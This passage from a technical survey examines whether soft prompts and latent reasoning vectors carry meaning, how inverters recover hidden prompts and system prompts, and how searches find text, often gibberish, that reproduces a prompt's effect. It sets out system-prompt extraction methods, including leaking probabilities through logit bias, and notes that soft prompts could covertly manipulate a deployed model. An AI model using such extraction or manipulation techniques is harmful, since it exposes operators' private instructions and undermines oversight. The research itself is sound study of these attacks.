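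Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test with more balanced mixtures. They picked steps where the two leading tokens would have led to very different predictions, and weighted them 0.6 and 0.4. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the top predictions from the mixture with those from each token alone. In the first two or three layers, the overlap with both tokens' predictions grew. In later layers, the overlap rose to 100% for the stronger token and fell for the weaker one. The network thus began to process both tokens and then dropped the weaker one, even though its weight was only slightly lower.

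Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed Pythia 1B mixtures of random tokens in equal shares. The logit-lens predictions stayed spread over many tokens through most of the network and became concentrated in the last layers. In a copy with random weights they stayed spread out throughout, and across versions saved during training the concentration appeared gradually. They infer that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to a single token. However, a confident prediction need not come from a single component of the mixture, because two different words can have the same likely continuation.

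These findings are compatible with the answers about apples and bananas. A mixture near the halfway point can produce an answer the model would not favour for either word alone, but Soft Thinking rarely feeds the model such a mixture.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some mixtures lead the model down a different path than their top token alone would. They got better results, on average, by adding random noise to the weights so that a less probable token sometimes has the largest share. This gain doesn't show that the model uses several components at once, because the noise also lets it try different paths.

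*CoTS* (2026) notes that repeatedly feeding mixtures to a frozen model can make its text unstable or repetitive, and proposes blending each mixture with the embedding of a sampled token. One would expect such problems if the vectors gradually pushed the network into unusual states.

### Activations as steps of reasoning

Coconut fine-tunes a model in stages, each time replacing another written reasoning step with a vector. This vector is the last layer's activation fed back as the next input, not an average of word embeddings. Because the fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the vectors can take on a role they would not have in a frozen model.

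Hao and colleagues, who developed Coconut, reported that its vectors let a model explore several paths at once on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles. One puzzle states that every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax, then asks whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 and three small SmolLM2 models the same way, then removed the vectors. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them. When they converted the vectors into scores for the words in the puzzle, the final answer dominated from the first vector onwards. The models had apparently found the answer while processing the question and then carried it along.

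*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes Coconut's vectors as placeholders, since disturbing them has little effect on the model's reasoning. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) summarizes experiments by Suleymanzade and colleagues in which Coconut and a related method, CODI, did not benefit from training on additional valid solutions to each problem. On tasks where the vectors have so little effect, they can hardly mean much to the model.

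*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. The models needed at least some of the vectors to reach their usual answers on arithmetic problems, but on logic puzzles they almost always gave the same answer when the experimenters cut the vectors off at the start.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into its ten most probable tokens and looked for the steps of a correct solution. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The top token was "30" for one vector, "40" for a later one and "70" for the last, which are the two subtotals and the answer. When they also counted numbers in the question as available, they found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems the model got right and 24% to 36% of those it got wrong,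 across four combinations of method and model. They found solutions taken from other problems in only 2% to 8% of cases, so chance matches alone do not explain these results.

They then changed numbers in the questions. If a vector encodes "ten times three", changing the three to a four should change its top number from 30 to 40. They did this three times for each step. For Coconut on GPT-2, every step of a solution passed all three checks in 67% of the correctly answered problems, and at least one check in 93%. The rates for Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B were up to 49 percentage points lower. Where the checks succeed, the vectors meet one criterion for meaning quite well, since their content changes with the problem as the arithmetic requires.

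But Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that the models use these numbers to reach their answers. They also trained versions that could answer directly, with written steps, or with vectors. On arithmetic, the vectors clearly beat direct answers in only one of the four combinations, by 5.9 points. A model may therefore compute orderly intermediate results that add little to its accuracy.

Unlike a soft prompt, each vector is a last-layer activation, the kind of vector that the model normally converts into token scores, and training made it take the place of a written calculation. These differences may also help explain why the vectors are readable.

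Models trained from the start with such vectors depend on them much more. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers on a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of the puzzles with its vectors and 13.8% without them. The vectors gave the most weight to the correct next step but also gave substantial weight to other possible steps, which is the parallel search that Soft Thinking was supposed to provide. Even models that had first learned to solve the puzzles in written steps searched in parallel, so training on discrete tokens does not always prevent it.

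*SuperThoughts* (2026) goes further and assigns the role in advance. It trains a model on vectors that each compress two reasoning tokens, and the model has to predict the next two tokens from them. Training can evidently give a vector a systematic role, but an ordinary soft prompt is given to a model that wasn't trained to use it.

### Is soft prompting a bug?

Bailey and colleagues found that soft prompts lie apart from natural language in the embedding space, and they suggest that soft prompting may be a bug. They argue that someone could use soft prompts to manipulate a deployed model, since no one can read them.

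A soft prompt vector's distance from word embeddings is a good reason to distrust nearest-word readings, but it is weak evidence about whether the vector has meaning. Image vectors also differ from word embeddings, and language models can still use them. Meaning depends on how the model's layers process a vector. But unlike an image vector, a soft prompt has to work for only one task, and nothing in its training loss rewards a vector for combining with other inputs. Tests of newly coined words, and tools that split activations into recognizable features, give more direct evidence about meaning.

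Another argument for the second view is that training prompts for the same task can produce quite different vectors, depending on where training began. If the task had one natural representation, they should perhaps converge. But different embeddings can have the same content, as "be brief" and "keep it short" nearly do. This also seems true of trained vectors, at least for the purpose they were trained for. In Trabucco and colleagues' experiments with image models, embeddings that started near different words sometimes produced almost identical pictures.

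The comparison with synonyms fails if the prompts agree only on the task they were trained for. One could train ten prompts from different starting points to shorten everyday answers, then test them on requests for programs, legal texts or poems. If all ten shortened the responses in the same way, they would probably share a meaning, but if each failed in its own way, they would share only an effect on the training questions.

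### Transfer to other models

If a learned vector represents a concept, one might expect other models to recognize it. Trabucco and colleagues tested this with their three models: Stable Diffusion, the object detector OWL-v2 and an image classifier. Since each model has its own embedding space, they needed a way to convert vectors from one to another. They took more than 40,000 words that both models know and fitted a matrix $T$ that brings each word's embedding in the first model, $y(w)$, as close as possible to its embedding in the second, $x(w)$:

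$$T=\arg\min_T\;\sum_w \lVert x(w)-T\,y(w)\rVert^2$$

Converting embeddings from one model to another with a fitted matrix worked well for ordinary words. Even words left out when fitting the matrix did nearly as well after conversion as the second model's own embeddings, with a small loss in detection. But a learned embedding trained to make Stable Diffusion draw a particular object usually did not help the other models find or classify it, at least when training had kept the embedding close to its starting word. Trabucco and colleagues conclude that such embeddings are more like adversarial perturbations (small changes to an input that exploit peculiarities of one network) than like words.

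The matrix may be partly responsible for the failure. It was fitted only to how differences between words in one model correspond to those in the other, while a learned embedding consists of a word plus a small shift in whatever direction helped with the task. If words hardly vary in that direction, the fitting provided little information about how to convert the shift. Trabucco and colleagues found that random vectors near ordinary words transferred well, but this shows only that the matrix preserves the word despite some noise, since a random shift has no content to lose.

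Language models may behave differently. Trabucco and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some soft prompts did transfer between language models with the same architecture and task but different weights, which suggests that these prompts rely on something the models have in common.

If soft prompts fail to transfer between models, that is evidence against the idea that they are missing words in a code all models share. They may still mean something to the model they were trained on, because any vector from the middle of one network, even one computed from plain English, is useless to another network without a suitable conversion.

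## How are hidden text prompts recovered, and what happens when there was no text?

A soft prompt's vectors work only in one model, but that model's outputs are ordinary probabilities and text, which another network can take as input. Since 2023 researchers have trained networks, called inverters, to recover a hidden prompt from a language model's outputs. The usual target is a private message or a system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's question. An inverter would also return text if it were given the outputs of a soft-prompted model. Knowing where inverters get their words helps in judging how useful that text would be.

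### From next-token probabilities

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built the first inverter that works from next-token probabilities in *Language Model Inversion*. They began by testing how much of a prompt these probabilities preserve. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, then compared the model's predictions for the two versions at increasing distances from the change. The KL divergence shrank towards zero, but many bits of the stored probabilities still differed. KL gives most weight to likely tokens, and the change still affected the probabilities of the thousands of unlikely ones. Two prompts can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour and still be distinguishable by their output probabilities.

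The inverter takes the log-probabilities that Llama 2, the target model, assigns to the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It cuts this list into 42 pieces, and small networks convert each piece into a vector. T5-base, a Google model with 222 million parameters, then writes the prompt from these vectors. Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained the inverter on about 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the probabilities it produced. On new prompts from the same collection, the inverter recovered 27% exactly for Llama 2 7B and 23% for the chat version. A similar inverter that received only a generated reply recovered none exactly.

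Some wrong answers were fluent and specific. One hidden prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* appeared. The inverter returned a question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, with the correct year for Salinger's novel. The probabilities favoured neither title. They apparently conveyed the form of the question, and T5 filled in a book from its training data.

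A service that hides its probabilities can still leak them if it lets users add a bonus to a token's score. The smallest bonus that makes a token the most likely one equals the gap between its log-probability and that of the original top token. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and another token 0.05, the bonus is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Finding this bonus for every token reveals the full list of probabilities.

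### Why a few thousand probabilities are enough

Collecting 32,000 numbers for every generated token takes a lot of work, so the 2023 inverter used only the first list. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses linear algebra to avoid most of this work.

Let $h$ be the model's final hidden state, a vector of $D$ numbers, and let $w_i$ be the row of the output matrix that belongs to token $i$. The token's score is $w_i\cdot h$, and its log-probability is

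$$\log p_i=w_i\cdot h-\log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}$$

The last term is the same for every token. Subtracting the log-probability of some reference token $r$ therefore removes it:

$$\log p_i-\log p_r=(w_i-w_r)\cdot h$$

Each such difference gives one linear equation in the $D$ unknown entries of $h$. If $D$ of these equations are independent, they determine $h$, and $h$ determines all the other probabilities. So $D+1$ log-probabilities contain as much information as the whole list.

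Suppose a model has a hidden state of two numbers, $h=(\ln 2,\ln 3)$, and a vocabulary of five tokens:

| Token | Row of the output matrix | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2/16 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3 | 3/16 |
| C | (1, 1) | 6 | 6/16 |
| D | (2, 0) | 4 | 4/16 |
| E | (0, 0) | 1 | 1/16 |

Someone who knows the matrix can work out $h$ from the probabilities of A, B and E alone. A is twice as likely as E, so the first number in $h$ is $\ln 2$. B is three times as likely as E, so the second is $\ln 3$. C must then be six times as likely as E, and D four times as likely.

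Llama 2 7B has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so 4,097 log-probabilities are enough to replace the full 32,000. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 can replace 100,277. They choose tokens at random and use about 100 more than the minimum, because some tokens have nearly identical rows in the output matrix and their equations add little information. The attacker doesn't need to know this matrix, because the differences between log-probabilities still give $h$ multiplied by some fixed unknown matrix, and the inverter can learn to work with that.

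With only one list of probabilities, the new inverter recovered 24% of the familiar kind of prompt from Llama 2 Chat, about the same as before. Its greater efficiency made it practical to use the lists from 64 successive tokens of the reply, which raised the rate to 51%. Later tokens help because a reply tends to repeat or paraphrase the request. In one case, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" from the prompt only after the reply had mentioned "fear".

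The recovered hidden state would identify a soft prompt less well than a text, because many soft prompts can share one final activation.

### From generated text

Most users of a chat service receive only text. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, train an inverter for this case by running next-token prediction backwards. The probability of a prompt $x$ given a reply $y$ can be split up from the end as easily as from the beginning:

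$$p(x\mid y)=\prod_{t} p(x_t\mid x_{t+1},\dots,x_n,\,y)$$

A model that predicts the previous token can start from a reply and write the prompt from its last token to its first. To get training data, Suhail and colleagues start the target model once from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, let it continue to 256 tokens, and reverse the result. They train an ordinary language model on these reversed sequences so that it learns to predict the previous token, then fine-tune it on 400 real prompts with the target model's replies.

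The target was a small chat model, Qwen3 0.6B, and the test used 100 further prompts. The recovered prompts scored 63 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. The best version of output2prompt, an earlier text-based method, scored 41. *PTP* also reports an "exact match" score of 64.8. This can't be the percentage of prompts recovered whole, because each of those would score 100 on token overlap, making the average at least 64.8, and the reported average is 63.6.

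Sampling from the inverter several times produces multiple candidate prompts. For a reply about competitors' prices, one of seven candidates was the original question, and another was about how to identify marketing strategies that attract clients. Suhail and colleagues accept any prompt that leads to a similar reply, so they are looking for a behavioural equivalent, but they judge it on a single reply.

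Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, train an encoder to turn the target model's reply into a sequence of vectors. They feed these vectors to the same model, kept frozen, in place of token embeddings, and the model writes out the hidden prompt. The vectors match no text, much like a soft prompt, but the encoder computes new ones for each reply. The method recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, averaged over eight datasets.

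An inverter that works from the text of a model's reply can't tell apart prompts that produce the same reply. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to "2".

### From a sentence embedding

Search systems often store one vector for a whole passage, computed by a separate network so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. This vector, called a sentence embedding, is different from the token embeddings at a language model's input. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes vec2text, a loop that recovers the passage from its vector. One network drafts a text from the vector. The program then computes the draft's embedding, and a second network writes a corrected draft using the current draft, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors. The program repeats the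 embedding and correction up to 50 times.

In one example, the passage described a German glass artist. The first draft had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target. After two corrections, only a comma was missing, and the third added it.

Vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from one network's embeddings when it kept several candidates at each step. None of its first drafts matched the original exactly. In a simpler version that kept one candidate per step, removing the feedback from re-embedding reduced exact recovery from 52% to 4%. Recovery was also lower for longer passages. With an OpenAI embedding network, vec2text exactly recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens and 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens.

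Recovering the text is easier for an attacker who obtains the activations at every position, as SipIt showed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also recovers text from GPT-2's last-layer activations.

### Exact recovery and similar wording

Nazir and colleagues compared several inverters on Llama 2 7B Chat. The familiar prompts in the table come from the same collection as the inverters' training data, but were not used in training. The others come from a set of programming tasks and from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers.

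| Input to the inverter | Familiar prompts, exact (%) | Programming tasks, exact (%) | Anthropic requests, exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of probabilities (2023 method) | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Generated text (output2prompt) | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| 64 lists of probabilities (2025 method) | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The 2025 method did better on unfamiliar programming tasks than on familiar prompts, probably because a reply to such a task often begins by restating it. All three methods did much worse on the Anthropic requests. Newer models may also be harder to invert. With 32 lists from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the rates were 33%, 22% and 5%.

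Similarity scores are much higher than these and can hide large differences. For example, a recovered system prompt could score very well even with one prohibition missing. Ye and colleagues recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, but GPT-4o rated the recovered texts 94 out of 100 on average. When Suhail and colleagues applied their method to Llama 2 Chat instead of Qwen, BLEU fell from 63 to 17, while the cosine similarity between recovered and original prompts fell only from 86 to 84. Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting cosine similarity because nearly all methods score high on it.

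*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied vec2text to newer commercial embedding networks, with at most five corrections. For a recent OpenAI network, vec2text recovered 24.5% of general instructions exactly, and a similarity score based on word meanings averaged 95 out of 100. They did not test what the inverter returns when given the vector of a different text, a comparison that matters even more for soft prompts. Without it, as they acknowledge, nobody can tell how much of the similarity comes from the vector and how much from the inverter's tendency to write plausible instructions.

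### When the hidden prompt was never text

All these inverters learn from examples in which a text produced the output. They write their answers token by token, so they return a text whatever they receive, and none of them has a way to report that there was no text. For a generated reply $o$, an ideal inverter computes

$$p(s\mid o)=\frac{p(o\mid s)\,p(s)}{\sum_{s'}p(o\mid s')\,p(s')}$$

where $p(s)$ is how common the text $s$ is among prompts. The sum in the denominator runs over texts only, so the texts share all the probability even if none of them explains the reply well. Suppose a soft prompt gives a certain reply a probability of $10^{-20}$. After "Answer briefly" the same reply has a probability of $10^{-40}$, and after "Answer in French" $10^{-50}$. If these were the only two candidates and equally common, the inverter would be almost certain of "Answer briefly", although the soft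 prompt made the reply $10^{20}$ times as likely.

A real inverter may do worse, because outputs from a soft-prompted model may be unlike any in its training data. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues came close to testing this when they added random noise to sentence embeddings as a defence. A noisy vector is near the embedding of a real passage but almost surely isn't the embedding of any passage. A small amount of noise lowered search quality only from 0.302 to 0.296, but it reduced the BLEU score of the recovered text from 80 to 10. The inverter still wrote a text each time, but usually the wrong one. Morris and colleagues suggest that training the inverter on noisy vectors might help.

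Vec2text allows a partial check, since the program can compare the final draft's embedding with the target. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues assume that a cosine similarity of exactly 1 identifies the original text. If the target came from no text, the similarity should never reach 1. But it also stays below 1 for many ordinary passages that the program fails to recover, so a score just below 1 doesn't show whether a text existed.

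Suppose a company attaches 20 trained vectors to a model to make it answer in two or three sentences. An outsider asks how magnets work and gives the short reply to an inverter. The inverter will most likely return "How do magnets work?", because replies echo the question. Mishra and colleagues' nearest-token search on steered activations failed in a similar way, usually returning the user's question without the effect of steering. To isolate what the vectors contribute, the outsider would need replies to many questions and an inverter trained to return only what came before the question.

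If that inverter returned "Answer in no more than three sentences", the outsider would learn that the replies resemble those produced by such an instruction. The recovered text would be a useful hypothesis about the vectors, but it would not show that anyone had written the instruction, or that the vectors limit the number of sentences rather than, for example, words. The vectors might also do something else, such as suppress safety warnings. The details of the text deserve the least trust, because an inverter can supply them from its training, as it did with Salinger's novel. The outsider also could not score the text for exact match or similarity, since there would be no original to compare it with.

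### Running the recovered text

The outsider could still put the recovered text $s$ in front of new questions and compare the model's predictions with those under the soft prompt $P$. The share of the soft prompt's effect that the text reproduces is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,s)}{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\text{no prompt})}$$

with both divergences averaged over the same questions and replies. If the divergence is 0.80 without any prompt and 0.30 with the recovered text, the text accounts for 62.5% of the effect.

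If the hidden prompt was text and the inverter recovers it exactly, the divergence is zero, apart from rounding. If it was a soft prompt drawn at random, the divergence would almost surely stay above zero whatever the recovered text. But a divergence above zero does not prove that the prompt was soft, because one wrong word in the recovered text also causes one. The outsider could estimate how much divergence is normal for text prompts by hiding ordinary instructions and inverting those. If the divergence for the unknown prompt were much larger, the recovered text would be a poor explanation of that prompt, though another text might still do better.

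Even a sensible text can have far less effect than the soft prompt it is meant to describe. Given Zhang and colleagues' mathematics prompts, an inverter might well return an instruction to check intermediate results, but their handwritten instructions of that kind reproduced almost none of the soft prompt's effect.

Two of the inversion papers already rerun the model on the prompts they recover. Ye and colleagues optionally generate several candidates and keep the one that makes the observed reply most probable, which raised exact recovery from 6.65% to 7.05% in one test. This ranking always puts one candidate first, even if all are poor. Suhail and colleagues generate new replies from the recovered prompts, compare them with the original replies, and find that differently worded prompts often lead to similar replies. This comparison would be too lenient for a soft prompt, because two replies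 about magnets are similar whether or not an instruction to be brief came first. The formula above avoids this by including the model's behaviour with the question alone.

A brief search found no study that applies an inverter to the outputs of a soft-prompted model. Methods that train a translator on soft prompts themselves differ because their training examples include inputs that were never text. A direct test of inverters could use two groups of soft prompts, one trained to imitate known written instructions, so that each has a text to recover, and one trained only on task examples. If the inverter returned the right instruction for the first group about as often as it does for real text, its training on text would not be the obstacle. Rerunning the model on the texts returned for the second group would then show how much of a soft prompt's effect the inverter's text can reproduce.

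## Can a text be found that does the same job?

One can search directly for the text that best reproduces a soft prompt's effect, rather than testing whatever text an inverter produces. On simple classification tasks, searches have found texts that provide more than half of a soft prompt's gain in accuracy. The soft prompts that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate mathematical reasoning are much harder to replace, and the few instructions anyone has tried perform far worse. Many of the texts that work best are gibberish, so finding a text that does the same job often doesn't show a reader what the soft prompt does.

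### The search problem

Let $P$ be the soft prompt, $\mathcal{V}$ the vocabulary and $n$ the number of tokens allowed. The best text is

$$s^*=\arg\min_{s\in\mathcal{V}^n}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid P,x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid P,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid s,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The questions $x$ come from a chosen set, and the model writes the replies $y$ with the soft prompt attached. Summed over a whole reply, the divergence equals

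$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid P,x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid s,x)\big]$$

Only the second term depends on $s$, so the best text is the one that makes the soft-prompted model's replies most probable. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) uses the same objective to match one text prompt with another. An experimenter can collect a set of replies once and score every candidate text on them.

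There are far too many candidates to try them all. With Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary, the number of 20-token texts is

$$128{,}256^{20}\approx 10^{102}$$

Changing just one token of a given text can produce about 2.6 million different texts. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't help directly, because it takes small steps and a token can only be swapped whole for another.

The length allowed for the text also matters. In experiments by Kuratov and colleagues, a single vector gave Llama 3.1 8B up to about 4,900 bits of information about a passage, while a token conveys about 17 bits. Replacing one such vector may therefore take nearly 300 tokens. A search that allows only one token per vector may fail simply because the text is too short.

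### How much of the gap a text closes

The share of the gap closed is the same measure as the share of the effect that a recovered text reproduces. Suppose a soft prompt shortens replies, and after the second sentence the model either stops or goes on:

| Prompt | Probability of stopping | Probability of going on | KL from the soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.36 |
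| "Be brief" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

The last value is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.19$. "Be brief" closes $1-0.19/1.36\approx 86\%$ of the gap, but it raises the probability of stopping only from 0.1 to 0.5, which is 57% of the way to 0.8. Small differences in probability add little to the KL divergence, so a text can close most of the gap and still leave a difference that users would notice.

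For their mathematics prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured the divergence from the stronger model, not from the soft-prompted one. The soft prompt lowered the average divergence per token from 0.225 to 0.030, while their best written instruction lowered it only to about 0.220.

### Swapping one token at a time

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used gradients to decide which tokens to try. Backpropagation gives the gradient $g_i$ of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. If token $w$ replaced the current token $s_i$, the loss would change by approximately

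$$\big(E[w]-E[s_i]\big)\cdot g_i$$

After one forward and one backward pass, the program can compute this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. It runs the model with each of the 10 or 100 most promising tokens in place, keeps the one that works best, and repeats the procedure many times.

The extra runs are necessary because the estimate is crude. In the earlier toy vocabulary, "good" is at (2, 0), "film" at (0, 2) and "London" at (4, 3). Suppose the current token is "film" and the gradient is $(-1,\,0.5)$. The estimated change in the loss is −3 for "good" and −3.5 for "London", so "London" looks better. But the gradient describes the slope at "film", and both alternatives are some distance away. Running the model may show that "good" lowers the loss while "London" raises it.

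Shin and colleagues searched for text prompts that classify accurately, without trying to match a soft prompt. On film reviews, RoBERTa Large, a model that fills in blanks, reached 91.4% accuracy with the prompt they found, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten one. Their prompt added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each review. Part of the improvement may come from the answer words, which their program also chose automatically, while the handwritten prompt used "fantastic" and "terrible".

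### Accumulating small steps

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents PEZ, an algorithm that uses gradient descent to find a prompt made of real tokens. PEZ keeps a list of free vectors, as in prompt tuning. At each step, it finds the token nearest to each vector, runs the model on those tokens and computes the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the free vectors. After the last step, it outputs the tokens nearest to the final vectors.

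Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and a vector starts at 0 and moves 0.2 towards 1 with every gradient step. Rounding to the nearest token after each step and discarding the remainder would return the vector to 0 every time. PEZ keeps the remainder, so the vector reaches 0.6 after three steps and its nearest token changes. PEZ also evaluates every step on real tokens, whereas ordinary nearest-word projection trains the vectors freely and rounds them only at the end.

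Wen and colleagues compared the resulting texts with soft prompts on GPT-2 Large. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the soft prompt's accuracy gain that the text achieved.

| Task | No learned prompt (%) | Text from PEZ (%) | Soft prompt (%) | Share of gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 58 |
| News topics, 2 training examples per topic | 58.3 | 70.9 | 74.9 | 76 |
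| News topics, 4 training examples per topic | 58.3 | 74.2 | 79.9 | 73 |

The film review figure for PEZ is slightly inflated because it averages the five prompts with the best validation accuracy. All these shares are based on accuracy, so the text and the soft prompt may still get different reviews wrong. But the texts can also help another model, while the soft prompt works only in GPT-2 Large. Texts found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of OPT 6.7B, a larger model from Meta, from 58.7% to 72.4%.

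PEZ does not always find a useful text. Patel and colleagues used it to find a prompt that would help T5-small, a Google model, answer yes/no questions about a passage. Accuracy with that prompt was 38%, the same as without a prompt, while their best soft prompt reached 62%.

*Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) compared texts and soft prompts on the KL objective. The researchers built random target distributions over the vocabulary of Llama 3.2 1B, then searched for prompts that would make the model's next-token probabilities match each target. Some prompts were five-token texts, and others were five free vectors. The free vectors generally came closer. In prompts that mixed the two, the match improved as free vectors replaced more of the tokens.

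This favours soft prompts, but a random distribution is a much stranger target than the outputs of a soft-prompted model, and even free vectors often failed to match one. Wang and colleagues found that distributions a language model had produced were easier to match, so the outputs of a soft-prompted model may also be easier.

### Asking a language model for the text

Since then, many methods have dropped gradients and let a language model write the prompts. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) attributes this shift to two problems with gradient methods, which need a lot of computation and produce tokens that people cannot interpret. To replace a soft prompt this way, one would show a language model some of the soft-prompted replies, ask it for instructions that might have produced them, score each instruction by its KL divergence, and ask for revisions of the best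 ones. The candidates would be readable, but the search would cover only texts that the language model generates.

Melamed and colleagues tested a single round of this, with text prompts as targets. For each of 100 instructions, they collected 100 replies from Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, and asked GPT-4 for a prompt that could have produced them. They also ran a token search based on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a successor to AutoPrompt. The search proposes replacement tokens at every position, tries a random sample of them and keeps the best.

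GPT-4's readable suggestions matched the original instructions about as well as the results of a token search that started from arbitrary tokens. When the search started from GPT-4's suggestion, it found a closer match than the suggestion itself for about 92% of the instructions. A language model's suggestions are therefore useful starting points for a search.

With soft prompts as targets, Kongsomjit and colleagues report that texts from their trained translator keep 32% of the performance.

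### Close matches that no one can read

For one of the 100 instructions, "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Its KL divergence from the original, measured over whole replies, was 16.3. The token search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. A typical reply to the original instruction was about 80 times less likely after the garbled text and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. These ratios are large because each is the product of the ratios for every token in the reply.

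GPT-4's question conveys what the original prompt means, but the model doesn't respond to it in the same way. The garbled text closely reproduces the model's response, though it tells a reader little about the prompt's meaning. Melamed and colleagues call such garbled texts evil twins.

The odd fragments contribute to the garbled prompts' effect, along with the few meaningful words. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, the garbled prompts generally lost more of their effect than the original instructions did. But the garbled prompts also work on models other than Vicuna, to varying degrees. With GPT-4 as the judge, Google's Gemini Pro fully answered the original request for 75 of the 100 garbled prompts, compared with 71 for Vicuna itself. The lowest count was 36, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. This test is more lenient than KL divergence, since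 a response can answer the request without resembling the original replies.

In these experiments, the original instruction is always a readable text with a divergence of zero. The search still ended on gibberish because it changes one token at a time and its objective doesn't reward readability. So a readable text may work even when the search returns an unreadable one. A soft prompt learned from task examples has no original instruction, and a good readable equivalent may or may not exist.

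### Rewarding readable text

A natural remedy is to add a readability term to the objective. Melamed and colleagues did this by penalizing texts to which a language model assigns low probability. The resulting texts contained fewer strange tokens, but for 70% of the instructions they matched the original less well than texts found without the penalty. Restricting the search to tokens that occur in ordinary English removed many odd characters and did not significantly change how well the texts matched.

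Patel and colleagues say an interpretable prompt should be faithful, meaning its nearest words reflect what the vectors do, and scrutable, meaning people can understand those words. They suggest several measures of faithfulness, including the squared difference between the model's token scores with the vectors and with the words. This measure can mislead, because adding the same number to every score in one set can increase the difference without changing any probability. KL divergence doesn't have this problem.

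For scrutability they use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model $q$:

$$\mathrm{Perplexity}(s)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log q(s_i\mid s_{<i})\Big)$$

Their objective adds perplexity to the task loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$J(s)=\mathcal{L}(s)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Perplexity}(s)$$

They planned to train soft prompts this way with PEZ, but switched to RLPrompt after PEZ did no better than using no prompt. RLPrompt uses reinforcement learning to train a network that writes prompts made of real tokens. These prompts are automatically faithful because each token is already its own nearest word, so the experiments test only whether a text prompt can be both accurate and readable.

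Without the perplexity term, the best five-token prompt for film reviews was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which was 81% accurate. With a small weight on perplexity, the best prompt was "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which was 71% accurate. When only perplexity counted, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. For prompts of 15 tokens, the small weight lowered accuracy from 78% to 69%, and the text mostly repeated "Site", "Manager" and "State".

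Repetition is an easy way to lower perplexity. Once a word has appeared several times in a row, a language model gives it a high probability of appearing again. A text can therefore have low perplexity without making sense, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor proxy.

They nevertheless describe the trade-off between interpretability and performance as fundamental. Their experiments can't establish this, because they used a very small model (DistilGPT2), a single search method, and a readability measure that gives "Site Site Site" a good score. A plain request to judge the review would be far easier to understand than any of these prompts, but DistilGPT2 may be too weak to follow it. A newer chat model would be more likely to follow readable instructions.

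### Mixtures of words are not texts

Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, report that one can always find a combination of text prompts that replaces a soft prompt and performs well. By a combination they mean a weighted sum of token embeddings at each position:

$$p_i\approx\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} r_{i,v}\,E[v]$$

Such a sum is another vector in the space of soft prompts. It usually matches no token, so users usually can't type it into a chat window.

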